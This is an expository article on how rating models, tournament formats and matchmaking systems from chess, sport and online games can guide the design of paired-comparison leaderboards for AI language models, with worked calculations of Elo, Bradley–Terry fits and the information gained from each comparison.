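# Tournament Design and Skill Matchmaking as Guides to Comparing AI Models

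## Paired comparisons, ratings and tournament formats

A paired comparison is one judgement of which of two items is better. Many rankings of AI language models use only paired comparisons, in which a judge (a person or another model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers also train models on these judgements. Organisers have ranked entrants from head-to-head results for well over a century in chess and sport, and for a few decades in competitive video games (esports). Designers of AI evaluations have adopted these competitions' rating scales and some of their ways of choosing opponents.

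Suppose a team wants to rank twelve models, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and can pay for 3,000 judgements. Spread evenly, that is about 45 per pair, enough to estimate each win rate only to within about 15 percentage points either way. More judgements would take time as well as money. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), graduate students judged pairs of answers and checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per judgement. At that pace, 3,000 judgements take 150 to 250 hours. So the team has to decide which pairs to compare, how to turn the results into scores, and when to stop.

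Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has faced all of these decisions in public. It is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. At the launch in May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023) first chose pairs using a provisional ranking from their own tests, then drew pairs uniformly to cover the whole pool (the set of models under comparison) better. They turned votes into scores with a method from chess, which they replaced within the year. Arena's policy, given in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to collect at least 1,000 votes on a new model and continue until its rating stabilises.

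### Why compare instead of scoring

Marks out of ten would be less work, since a judge could mark each answer once instead of comparing it with many others. But two judges may give the same answer different marks because they use the scale differently. Arena had about 90,000 voters by January 2024, and Chiang and colleagues thought it would be difficult to get so many people to follow one grading rubric. Asking only which answer is better avoids this problem. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) also cites several earlier studies in which assessors agreed more often on preferences than on absolute grades.

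Comparison also separates items that are close together. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that a person may put two items in the same "like" category and still prefer one when comparing them directly. Model judges have the same difficulty. In the experiments of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Asking a capable judge to compare the answers directly revealed differences that the coarse scores had hidden.

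But some of those differences may not be real. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges each scored two sets of answers, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner changed when they judged again. The obvious remedy is to allow ties, as Arena does. Comparisons also agree with human opinion better than single scores do, but are swayed more by superficial traits such as length and tone, according to research reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

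Comparisons also have no zero point. As Cattelan notes, two people can give the same preferences even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. The team with twelve models can learn from comparisons alone which model is best, but not whether it is any good.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The usual way to turn results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at it independently in 1929. Each item has one strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

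P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400)).

The 10 and the 400 are a matter of units. They put strengths in Elo points, after Arpad Elo, who designed the rating system that chess uses. Statisticians usually write the same formula with the number e and no 400, and one of their units equals about 174 Elo points. On the Elo scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
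|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The international chess federation (FIDE) uses a printed table that differs very slightly from the formula above. In its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023), the stronger player's expected score at a 400-point difference is 0.92. An older handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table.

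A small lead on this scale barely changes the chance of winning a vote. On 18 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 422 models and 9.2 million votes. The top model was rated 1,526, five points ahead of the second, which corresponds to a 50.7% chance of winning a vote between them. Even the fifteenth model, 35 points behind the leader, should win about 45% of its votes against it.

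Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, the best estimate is that A leads by 100 points. With more than two AI models, a computer adjusts all the strengths together until each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

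Ratings can predict results for pairs that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should beat C 76% of the time. Rating twelve models requires estimating only eleven numbers, because adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction, while a full table of win rates would require 66.

For this to work, a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's practices, lists this among the statistical model's conditions, along with unbiased sampling of the comparisons. The best-fitting strength for an unbeaten model is infinite, so evaluators pull extreme estimates towards the middle. *ArtifactArena* (2026), for example, starts every rating from a bell curve centred on 1,000 with a standard deviation of 800 points.

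### Elo's running update

Elo's system has the same formula at its core but a different way of estimating the strengths. Instead of fitting all results together, it adjusts two ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

The score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K scales the change in rating. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

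Suppose A has 1,500 points, B has 1,400, and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points and B loses the same number, which leaves them at 1,507.2 and 1,392.8. If A loses, A drops by 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points, so an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does.

The order of games affects Elo ratings because each expected score depends on the current ratings, which depend on earlier games. Suppose two models start at 1,000 with K at 32, and each wins five of their ten games. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A finishes at about 975 and B at about 1,025, a lead that gives B a predicted win rate of 57%. If B wins the first five instead, the ratings are reversed. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only the total wins, so it rates the two models equally in both cases.

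Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, studied this effect at a more realistic scale. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, then repeatedly shuffled the order of the results and recalculated the ratings. The ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the time, but when the true win rate was close to 50%, they crossed repeatedly within a single sequence, and more so with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles stabilized them. Some of the difficulty near 50% comes from chance in the results rather than from Elo. A model that truly wins 51% of its games will win fewer than half of 1,000 games about one time in four, and no rating method can then use those results to rank it first. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) also found, in real match data, that the ranks of language models changed with K, and that a couple of models' ranks stayed unstable even after much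 reshuffling.

A running update suits chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. FIDE also adds up the changes over a whole rating period, so only the order of the periods matters. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change between votes, so there is no reason for later votes to count for more.

### Arena's change of method in 2023

Arena began with the running update. At launch it had nine models and 4,700 votes, and its operators soon noticed that the ratings varied a good deal. They tried tuning K, then settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the resulting ratings, which gave stable scores. They also took their error bars from these shuffles, but the bars were too wide.

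In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, moved to a Bradley–Terry fit. In its *Chatbot Arena* update, LMSYS explained the change by two differences from chess. Chess needs a method that players around the world can apply game by game, whereas Arena has the complete record of votes and can fit them all together. Most of the models are also static, unlike chess players.

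LMSYS found that both methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. The error bars improved substantially for a team that has to decide when to stop collecting votes, because they were now appropriately wider for new models with few votes.

The assumption that models stay the same can fail, because a company can change a model behind its public interface without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it rated them separately, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. That is a large gap for what voters had seen as one model, though LMSYS said a change in its users or in the opposing models could also explain it.

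Arena's *FAQ* still lists Bradley–Terry as the ranking method in 2026. The word "Elo" is still used after the change of method, which can confuse readers. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, describes its method under the heading "Elo Rating" but fits a Bradley–Terry model. On most AI leaderboards, "Elo" now refers only to the rating scale, not to how the ratings are updated.

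### Four ways to arrange the matches

A rating method calculates ratings from match results, and a pairing rule decides which two items meet next. Sports use a few standard pairing rules.

In a round-robin every entrant meets every other once. With 32 entrants that takes 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 matches.

In a knockout, each match eliminates the loser, so a field of 32 needs 31 matches to produce a winner. Most of the ranking is still undecided at that point, because the sixteen entrants who lose in the first round all have the same record. To get a full ranking from a knockout, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, let the losers play on for the lower places, which raised the total to 80 matches.

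A Swiss-system tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds, which the organiser chooses, and eliminates nobody. In each round, entrants with similar scores play each other, and no two meet twice. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) reports that the Swiss teacher Julius Müller proposed the format and that a chess tournament first used it in 1895. Esports such as Counter-Strike and Rocket League now use variants. With 32 entrants, each round has 16 matches, so five rounds make 80 matches and 31 rounds would amount to a round-robin. Because each round's pairs depend on earlier results, the Swiss system is a form of adaptive pairing, the opposite of random pairing.

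Matchmaking continuously chooses opponents for players who arrive at different times, as in online games. It has no rounds or final match, so 32 entrants don't play a fixed number of matches. Arena is similar in that new models join almost every week and the site draws a new pair for each vote, but it draws most models with equal probability and doesn't look for opponents of similar skill. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes per model, 32 models would need 16,000 comparisons, since each comparison counts for two models.

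Judging two answers is quicker and noisier than playing a chess game to a result, so an evaluation that borrows one of these formats would normally use many judgements for each match. The last column below shows what the team could do with its 3,000 judgements.

| Format | Matches, 32 entrants | Matches, 12 models | Judgements per match, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 496 | 66 | 45 |
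| Swiss system | 16 per round (80 in five rounds) | 6 per round (24 in four rounds) | 125 |
| Knockout | 31 (80 with all places decided) | 11 | 272 |
| Matchmaking | no set number | no set number | no set number |

A format with fewer matches leaves more judgements for each pair that meets but provides none on the other pairs. The number of matches alone doesn't determine how accurately a format ranks its entrants.

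### One number per entrant

When Sziklai and colleagues simulate these formats, they give each player a single attribute, strength, and the stronger player is always more likely to win. The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo update share that assumption, as does anyone who reads a Swiss table or a leaderboard as an order of merit.

A single rating per model can't capture every pattern of preferences. Preferences may form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no three ratings can reproduce. Even between two models, a single rating gap may hide large differences between topics. Chiang and colleagues used a model as the judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 53% of the time on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, equivalent to leads of about 23 and 585 Elo points. Thirty prompts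 give only rough estimates, but chance can't explain a difference that large. GPT-4's lead over Llama on a leaderboard therefore depends on how many of the voters ask for code.

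## What pairings in chess, esports and sport are for

Organisers of competitions want more from a pairing rule than an accurate ranking. According to *Tournament design*, a review of research on tournament rules (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024), a tournament should rank contestants in their true order of strength, but it should also treat them equally, produce exciting matches and give nobody a reason to lose on purpose. An evaluator comparing AI models mostly needs accuracy, so before borrowing a rule, it helps to know which parts improve the ranking and which are there for the players or the audience.

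### The Swiss system in chess

FIDE's current Swiss rules took effect in February 2026. Several pairing methods fit FIDE's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (2025). Major tournaments usually use the Dutch system, for which FIDE (2025) gives detailed instructions. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The arbiter sorts the players into score groups, each containing everyone with the same score. Within a group, the order normally follows the players' ratings before the tournament.
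2. Starting with the top group, the arbiter splits each group into an upper and a lower half and pairs the first player of one half with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. In a group of eight, player 1 meets player 5 and player 4 meets player 8.
3. If two players have already met, or both must have the same colour, the arbiter reorders the lower half. If no order works, players swap between the halves.
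4. Anyone without an opponent moves down to the next score group.
5. If the total number of players is odd, one player sits out the round and normally receives the points for a win.

Colours matter in chess pairings because White has the advantage of moving first. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner, 2021) uses win probabilities that another researcher estimated from almost four million games. By those estimates, a player rated 2400 who faces a 2200-rated opponent scores an average of 0.76 points with White and 0.705 with Black. FIDE therefore limits the difference between a player's number of games with White and with Black to two, and bars the same colour three times in a row, with some exceptions. Evaluators have a similar problem if a judge tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, and they can solve it by putting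 each model first equally often.

Thirteen of the Dutch system's 21 numbered criteria deal with colours or with players who recently met someone from another score group. None of the 21 accounts for how uncertain a player's rating is. FIDE also requires that different arbiters and programs produce identical pairings, and that the person in charge can explain them. These requirements protect players against favouritism, but they don't make the ranking more accurate.

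The choice of opponents within a score group affects the accuracy of the final ranking. Führlich and colleagues simulated 100,000 tournaments with 32 players and seven rounds, and measured how closely the final order matched the players' true strengths. The Monrad method, which produces even games by pairing neighbours in the group (1–2, 3–4), gave by far the worst rankings. The Burstein method, which pairs the strongest with the weakest (1–8, 2–7), gave some of the best, and the Dutch system came in between.

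This is surprising, because an even game seems like the natural way to find the stronger of two players. Führlich and colleagues attribute it to upsets. The closer two players are in strength, the more often the weaker one wins, and each upset makes it harder to rank both players correctly. The scoring probably adds to the problem, because a win in a Swiss tournament earns one point whoever the opponent was, and seven rounds give errors little chance to cancel out. A Bradley–Terry fit accounts for opponents' strength, so Burstein's advantage may not carry over to an evaluation that uses one.

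*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) presents a rule that does aim for information, choosing the set of pairs that should add most to what the organiser knows about the players' strengths. According to Führlich and colleagues, it did better than both random and Swiss pairing when the tournament lasted at least 16 rounds, but almost all real Swiss chess tournaments have fewer than ten. Evaluators of AI models can run many more rounds. If each of the twelve models from the earlier example is judged once per round, 3,000 judgements make 500 rounds.

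### Seeded knockouts

In a knockout, the organiser usually makes all the pairing decisions before the first match, by placing the players in a bracket. If the organiser places 32 players at random, the two best land in the same half 48% of the time, and then only one of them can reach the final. Seeding prevents this. For eight players, the standard method works as follows:

1. Rank the players by their past results.
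2. Put players 1 and 2 in opposite halves, so that they can only meet in the final.
3. Put player 4 in player 1's half and player 3 in player 2's half, so that they can meet the top two in the semi-finals at the earliest.
4. Fill the remaining places so that the first-round matches are 1–8, 4–5, 2–7 and 3–6.

Seeding keeps strong players from being knocked out early by even stronger ones, and it saves the match between the favourites for the end. However, it makes the first round dull by pairing the strongest players with the weakest. Devriesere and colleagues cite a study of eight-player knockouts in which the best bracket for close matches opens by pairing the players ranked 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. That bracket eliminates one of the two best players in the first round.

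Excitement and accuracy conflict in whole leagues too. In one study in the review, adding a playoff stage to the Czech ice hockey league cut the strongest team's chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%. A league without playoffs is more accurate but has many matches with little at stake. In the second half of the 2004/05 English Premier League season, 52% of matches had no effect on which team would win the title.

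Standard seeding doesn't always favour the best player. With eight players and one common formula for win chances, the second-best player is more likely than the best to reach the final. If the best player wins their first match, they face number 4 or 5 in the semi-final, while the second-best may meet number 6. In American college basketball, teams seeded 10th and 11th typically get further than those seeded 8th and 9th, who almost certainly face the top seed if they reach the second round.

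A more basic difficulty for evaluators is that seeding requires a ranking in advance, and for a pool of new models, the evaluation is supposed to produce that ranking.

### Matchmaking in online games

Online games have to find opponents for whoever is waiting, so they need to make matches quickly. *Cinder* (Pal, 2026) describes a matchmaking system for teams that is meant to be both fast and fair, since both affect whether players stay. Matching teams by average skill can produce lopsided games, for example between a team rated 10, 50 and 90 and a team rated 50, 50 and 50, which have the same average. Cinder first checks quickly whether the two teams' skill ranges overlap enough, ignoring outliers. It runs a second check, which takes more computation, only on teams that pass the first. This check sorts the players into skill levels and measures how far apart the two line-ups are.

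Skill may not be the main consideration in matchmaking. Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty shooting games, lists connection quality as the most critical factor in its *Matchmaking Series* (2024), and skill as one of several others. One reason to keep teams balanced, according to Call of Duty (2024), is that one-sided games make players leave, which shrinks the pool of available opponents.

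Activision tested this in early 2024 by giving skill less weight in matchmaking for half the players of Modern Warfare 3. The return rate fell for 90% of those players, and the rate of quitting matches rose by 80%, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*. These figures measure player retention, not the accuracy of player ratings.

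The weight given to skill in matchmaking is also a product decision that can change from one game to the next. In July 2026, Call of Duty announced that it would further reduce the role of skill in Black Ops 7 matchmaking (Mahmoud, *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking*). Three months later, Modern Warfare 4 launched without any playlist that ignores skill (Highton, 2026, *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist*).

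### TrueSkill and match quality

TrueSkill is the rating system Microsoft developed for its Xbox Live gaming service. Games from Halo 3 to Forza Motorsport 7 have used it, and Halo Infinite uses its successor. According to Microsoft Research, TrueSkill tracks players' skills in order to match them into competitive games. An AI evaluation, by contrast, chooses opponents in order to get good ratings.

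TrueSkill stores two numbers for each player: an estimate of skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A third number, β, is the same for everyone and describes how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, define the quality of a match between two players as

quality = √(2β² / (2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2 × (2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))).

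The formula divides the chance of a draw by the highest chance possible, so a match scores 1 when the two players' skills are equal and known exactly. The first factor falls as either player's uncertainty grows, even if the skill estimates are equal. The second factor falls as the estimates move apart.

A new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, and β is half of σ, about 4.17. So 2β² is 34.7 and each new player's σ² is 69.4. For two new players, the second factor is 1 because their μ values are equal, and the quality is √(34.7 / 173.6) = 0.45. For two players with equal μ and σ = 1, the quality is √(34.7 / 36.7) = 0.97.

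The table below compares these scores with the information one game would give about the players' skills, calculated using TrueSkill's update and assuming that draws are impossible and skills don't change.

| Players, all with equal ratings | Match quality | Uncertainty before and after one game |
|---|---|---|
| Two new players | 0.45 | 8.33 → 7.19 for both |
| One new, one established | 0.57 | 8.33 → 6.34 for the new player, almost no change for the other |
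| Two established players | 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.99 for both |

The match with the highest quality score gives the system the least new information about the players' skill. The formula gives a match between two new players a score of 0.45. Two established players 7.5 points apart would get the same score, even though the stronger one should win about 89% of the time. The example code for TrueSkill, a free Python package that implements the system, prints a warning that a match is "not so fair" if its quality is below 0.50, so every match between two new players would trigger it.

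This makes sense for players, because two newcomers with the same estimate may still be far apart in skill, and their game could easily be one-sided. An evaluator has the opposite interest, since new models most need comparisons.

Herbrich and colleagues wrote that the goals of matchmaking and of finding the most informative matches "are aligned", because a good match has an unpredictable result. This is true when all players' ratings are equally certain, since both goals are then met by pairing opponents with similar ratings. The two goals conflict when some players are new and others are established.

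TrueSkill is good at finding even games, which is what Microsoft wanted from it. Herbrich and colleagues tested it on games from a trial version of Halo 2. TrueSkill and Elo each picked the 20% of games that looked closest, and the other system predicted the results. Even games are harder to predict, so more errors suggest better picks. In one-on-one games, Elo got 41% of TrueSkill's picks wrong, while TrueSkill got 31% of Elo's picks wrong. Microsoft's service also showed that the choice of opponents can affect a whole rating scale. When newcomers kept losing their first few games, ratings overall sank below the starting value. The effect disappeared after a reset with stricter matching.

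### Pairing to keep players engaged

Some matchmaking research gives up even games as the goal. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing opponents so that as few players as possible stop playing. The authors came from the game company Electronic Arts and two universities, and the name stands for engagement optimised matchmaking. In one of the company's games, the share of players who stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

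| Last three results, latest on the right | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

EOMM uses patterns like this in four steps:

1. For every possible pair of waiting players, use their skill ratings to predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.
2. Predict how likely each player would be to stop after each of these results.
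3. Combine these into one expected risk for the pair.
4. Out of all the ways to pair up the whole pool, choose the one with the lowest total risk.

Suppose one player has just lost two games and another has just won two. Their risks add up to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6% if the first player wins and 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8% if the second wins. Leaving out draws, the expected total is 8.2% for an even match and 7.8% for a match that the first player has an 80% chance of winning. So the system looks for a weaker opponent for the player on a losing streak.

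Under this approach, the value of equal-skill pairing depends on what makes players leave. Even matches produce the most draws. If only the latest result affects whether players leave, even matches are therefore the best choice when a win plus a loss drives away more players than two draws, and the worst choice when it drives away fewer. If players' decisions depend only on what happened before the match, random pairing works as well as any other method.

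Chen and colleagues simulated the method with data from 36.9 million matches. In pools of 200 to 500 players, EOMM kept on average 0.7% more players per round than pairing by skill. In a pool of 100, it kept about 1% fewer, which they attributed to chance and the smaller choice of opponents. The average gain is weak evidence for the method, because the same model of quitting was used both to choose the pairs and to determine which players quit. The simulation couldn't show whether real players would behave as the model predicted.

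A more recent study, described in INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds*, treats matchmaking as a sequence in which each game influences what players do next, instead of judging each match separately. A researcher quoted in the piece says that fairness and engagement "are not always the same thing".

AI models don't quit after a losing streak, so an evaluation doesn't need to choose pairs that keep them playing. But volunteer judges do quit, and the operators of a public voting site might be tempted to show them the most entertaining pairs. EOMM's final step, which chooses the best set of pairs for the whole pool, is still useful because the same kind of calculation works with any goal. Glickman and Jensen also choose pairs this way, but they score each pair by expected information instead of the risk of losing players.

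### How accurately the formats rank players

Simulations can test the formats on accuracy alone. Sziklai and colleagues simulated each format a million times with 32 players, under six assumptions about win chances. Three used simple formulas based on the players' ranks, and three used Elo ratings from real competitions in chess, football and tennis. They mainly measured the number of inversions, pairs where the weaker player finished above the stronger one.

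For a given number of matches, the Swiss system ranked the whole field most accurately. Sziklai and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses earlier results to choose opponents but doesn't eliminate anyone after one unlucky loss. Its advantage over a knockout depended on the field and was only slight for the chess players, who were closely matched. A five-round Swiss tournament produced fewer inversions than a knockout with the same 80 matches in 56% of simulations with the chess ratings, 67% with the football ratings and 71% with the tennis ratings. With the largest skill gaps, the figure was 94%.

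Repeating the same match added little. Playing three matches per knockout pairing instead of one raised the total to 240 matches but reduced inversions by less than 8%. Seeding didn't help much either. It improved accuracy by up to 10% if the organiser already knew the true ranking, but by at most 3% with realistic errors, which Sziklai and colleagues estimated from 900 performances in chess tournaments.

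Other studies have reached different conclusions. Devriesere and colleagues list 15 studies of format accuracy, 11 of which rank some form of single knockout last. The studies agree less about the best format. Only three include the Swiss system. Appleton (1995) and Dinh and colleagues (2020) found it rather weak, while Sziklai and colleagues found it best. The table below shows these three studies and two others, by McGarry and Schutz (1997) and Scarf and colleagues (2009).

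| Study | Players | Assumed win chances | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appleton | 8 and 16 | Bell-curve formula | Best player wins | Seeded double knockout, double round-robin | Single knockout |
| McGarry and Schutz | 8 | Fixed table | Full order | Round-robin, seeded single and double knockouts | Single knockout with a different seeding |
| Scarf and colleagues | 32 | Estimated from Champions League football | Full order | Double round-robin | Single knockout |
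| Dinh and colleagues | 8 | Not specified | Full order | Round-robin | Single knockout |
| Sziklai and colleagues | 32 | Elo ratings and simple formulas | Full order | Swiss system | Single knockout |

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of matches. A double round-robin with 32 players has 992 matches, so we would expect it to beat a knockout. Round-robins also had the fewest errors in the simulations by Sziklai and colleagues. In their study, the Swiss system was best only among formats with equal numbers of matches, which is the comparison that matters to an evaluator with a fixed budget.

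The assumed win chances matter too. In the most even of the simple formulas, the best player beats the second-best 51% of the time and the weakest 81% of the time. In the most uneven, the best player beats the second-best 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower. Almost every study in the review uses its own model, and Devriesere and colleagues ask whether some results depend more on the model than on the tournament format.

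The studies also measure different things. Appleton counted how often the best player won, which ignores whether the others were ranked correctly. When Sziklai and colleagues looked only at the winner, the Swiss system lost much of its advantage, and knockout-based formats were about as good. So the evaluator first needs to decide whether to find the best model or rank them all.

Even the fairest of these comparisons may not carry over fully to AI models. Sziklai and colleagues ranked Swiss players by wins, using opponents' scores only to break ties, and ranked knockout players largely by how far they got. An evaluator could instead fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same match results, which might narrow or widen the differences between formats.

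The table below lists what each system is for and what could be useful in an evaluation.

| System | Main aims | Pairing rule | What an evaluator may borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss system in chess | A full ranking in few rounds, equal treatment | Equal scores meet, no repeats, balanced colours | Varied opponents, balanced answer order, a rule published in advance |
| Seeded knockout | Late meetings of favourites, excitement | Favourites start in separate parts of the bracket | Little, unless only the winner matters and a good early ranking exists |
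| Cinder | Fair games, short waits | Quick check of skill ranges, then a finer comparison | A cheap first filter when the pool is very large |
| TrueSkill | Even games | Prefer pairs with high match quality | The uncertainty attached to each rating, used to give uncertain models more comparisons |
| EOMM | Keeping players | Lowest total risk of quitting across the pool | The method of choosing all pairs together, with information as the goal |
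| Glickman and Jensen's design | Information about strength | Highest expected gain in information | The whole rule, if there are enough rounds |

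## How much a single comparison tells

An evaluator who chooses pairs for the information they provide, as Glickman and Jensen do, must measure that information. The usual measure is Fisher information, which describes how much one comparison narrows the estimate of the difference in strength.

### The information in one result

When a strong model beats a weak one, the evaluator learns little, because almost any estimate of the gap between them would have predicted that result. The evaluator learns more from comparing two evenly matched models, because the result is harder to predict.

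The calculation is simplest if we measure the stronger model's lead, d, in log-odds, where one unit is about 174 Elo points. That model's chance of winning is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

1. Compare the pair n times and estimate p by the share of wins. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n.
2. The evaluator wants d, not p. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so a small error in p becomes an error in d that is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large.
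3. The variance of the estimate of d is therefore p(1 − p)/n divided by the square of p(1 − p), which is 1/(n × p(1 − p)).

Each comparison adds p(1 − p), its Fisher information, to the precision, which is one divided by the variance. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity from the curvature of the likelihood.

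| Gap in Elo points | Chance that the stronger wins | Fisher information | Comparisons that equal 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.23 | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.08 | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,550 |

The information from a comparison falls slowly at first as the rating gap widens, then quickly. If the twelve models from the earlier example are evenly spaced over 200 points, random pairing yields an average of 0.234 per comparison. That is 94% of the maximum, so even perfect matching could save only about 6% of the judgements. If the models are spread over 1,000 points, random pairing yields an average of 0.113, about half as much as a comparison between neighbours.

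How much close matching helps depends on the pool of models. Arena's top fifteen models are all within 35 points of one another, so comparing any two of them gives at least 99% of the maximum information a single comparison can give. A leaderboard that also includes much older or smaller models has many pairs whose comparison would give little information.

The figures in the table are for a judge who always reads the answers. If the judge guesses in 30% of comparisons, and the evaluator knows this, the information from an evenly matched pair falls to 49% of what it was. For a pair 400 points apart it falls to 24%, so careless judging makes lopsided pairs a still worse choice.

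Comparisons can lose a lot of information without making the ranking much less accurate. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons among ten items and replaced 30% of the results with coin tosses. The typical ranking was almost as accurate as before, probably because most of the items were far enough apart that the comparisons had provided more evidence than the ranking needed. When they made the simulated results noisier, fewer coin tosses were enough to damage the ranking.

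### Why the whole graph matters

The Fisher information of a single comparison does not account for what the evaluator already knows. Earlier comparisons may already have given a precise estimate of the gap between two evenly matched models, in which case another judgement would add almost nothing. The precision of a score depends on the whole graph of comparisons, in which each model is a point and each compared pair is a line.

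Errors add up along a chain of comparisons. If A and B have been compared 100 times, B and C have been compared 100 times, and all three models are equally strong, the estimated gap between A and C is only as precise as 50 direct comparisons would make it. Separate chains between the same two models make the estimate more precise. The variance of the estimated gap combines like electrical resistance, in series along a chain and in parallel across separate chains.

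Suppose six models fall into two clusters. A, B and C are equally strong, and X, Y and Z are each 200 points weaker. The evaluator has compared every pair within each cluster 100 times, but the only comparisons between clusters are ten of A with X. The table shows the standard errors of two gaps between models, and how ten more comparisons would change them.

| Next ten comparisons | Standard error, A–B gap | Standard error, B–Y gap |
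|---|---|---|
| None | 28 points | 135 points |
| A with B | 27 points | 135 points |
| A with X | 28 points | 99 points |
| B with Y | 28 points | 93 points |

With a standard error of 135 points, the evaluator can't be confident which cluster is stronger. Ten comparisons across the gap cut that error by almost a third, while comparing A with B barely improves anything, even though it has the higher Fisher information (0.25 against 0.18). Comparing B with Y is slightly better than repeating A with X because it creates a second route between the clusters.

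A formula in Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, captures this. They study which pairs to show to human labellers, such as doctors comparing the severity of disease in two patients. Their measure of progress is the log-determinant of the information matrix, which grows as the overall volume of uncertainty about the scores shrinks. Their version treats every comparison as equally informative. With the Bradley–Terry weights put back in, one more comparison of a pair adds

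log(1 + p(1 − p) × v),

where v is the current variance of the estimated gap between the two models. The value of a comparison thus depends on two things: how unpredictable the result is and how little the evaluator knows about the gap. In the example, one comparison of B with Y adds about 16 times as much as one comparison of A with B.

If there were no comparisons between the clusters, v would be infinite. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why such a graph can't produce a ranking. Adding any constant to every score in one cluster wouldn't change the predicted result of any pair that had met, so no amount of data within the clusters would show which one is stronger.

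Matching by strength naturally leaves few comparisons that link distant parts of the ranking. If only similar models are compared, the estimated gaps between neighbours will be precise, but errors will build up from the bottom of the ranking to the top. One remedy is to reserve some comparisons for linking models across the ranking. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, which documents a software package for ranking by paired comparison, describes rounds with a fixed allocation for each of several types of pair. One type links ordinary items to a small set of reference items, which the program updates between rounds.

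### Expected information gain

The log-determinant formula looks at the whole graph but takes the current estimates at face value. A Bayesian rule goes further and works with a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible set of strengths in light of the results so far. It can then choose the next pair by expected information gain:

1. Fit the model to all results so far to get the posterior.
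2. For a candidate pair, calculate the probability that each model wins.
3. Work out what the posterior would become after each result.
4. Measure how far each new posterior is from the current one, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
5. Average the two distances, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.
6. Repeat for the other pairs and choose the one with the highest average.

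When the posterior is close to a bell curve, the result is about half the value of the formula above, so both methods favour much the same pairs.

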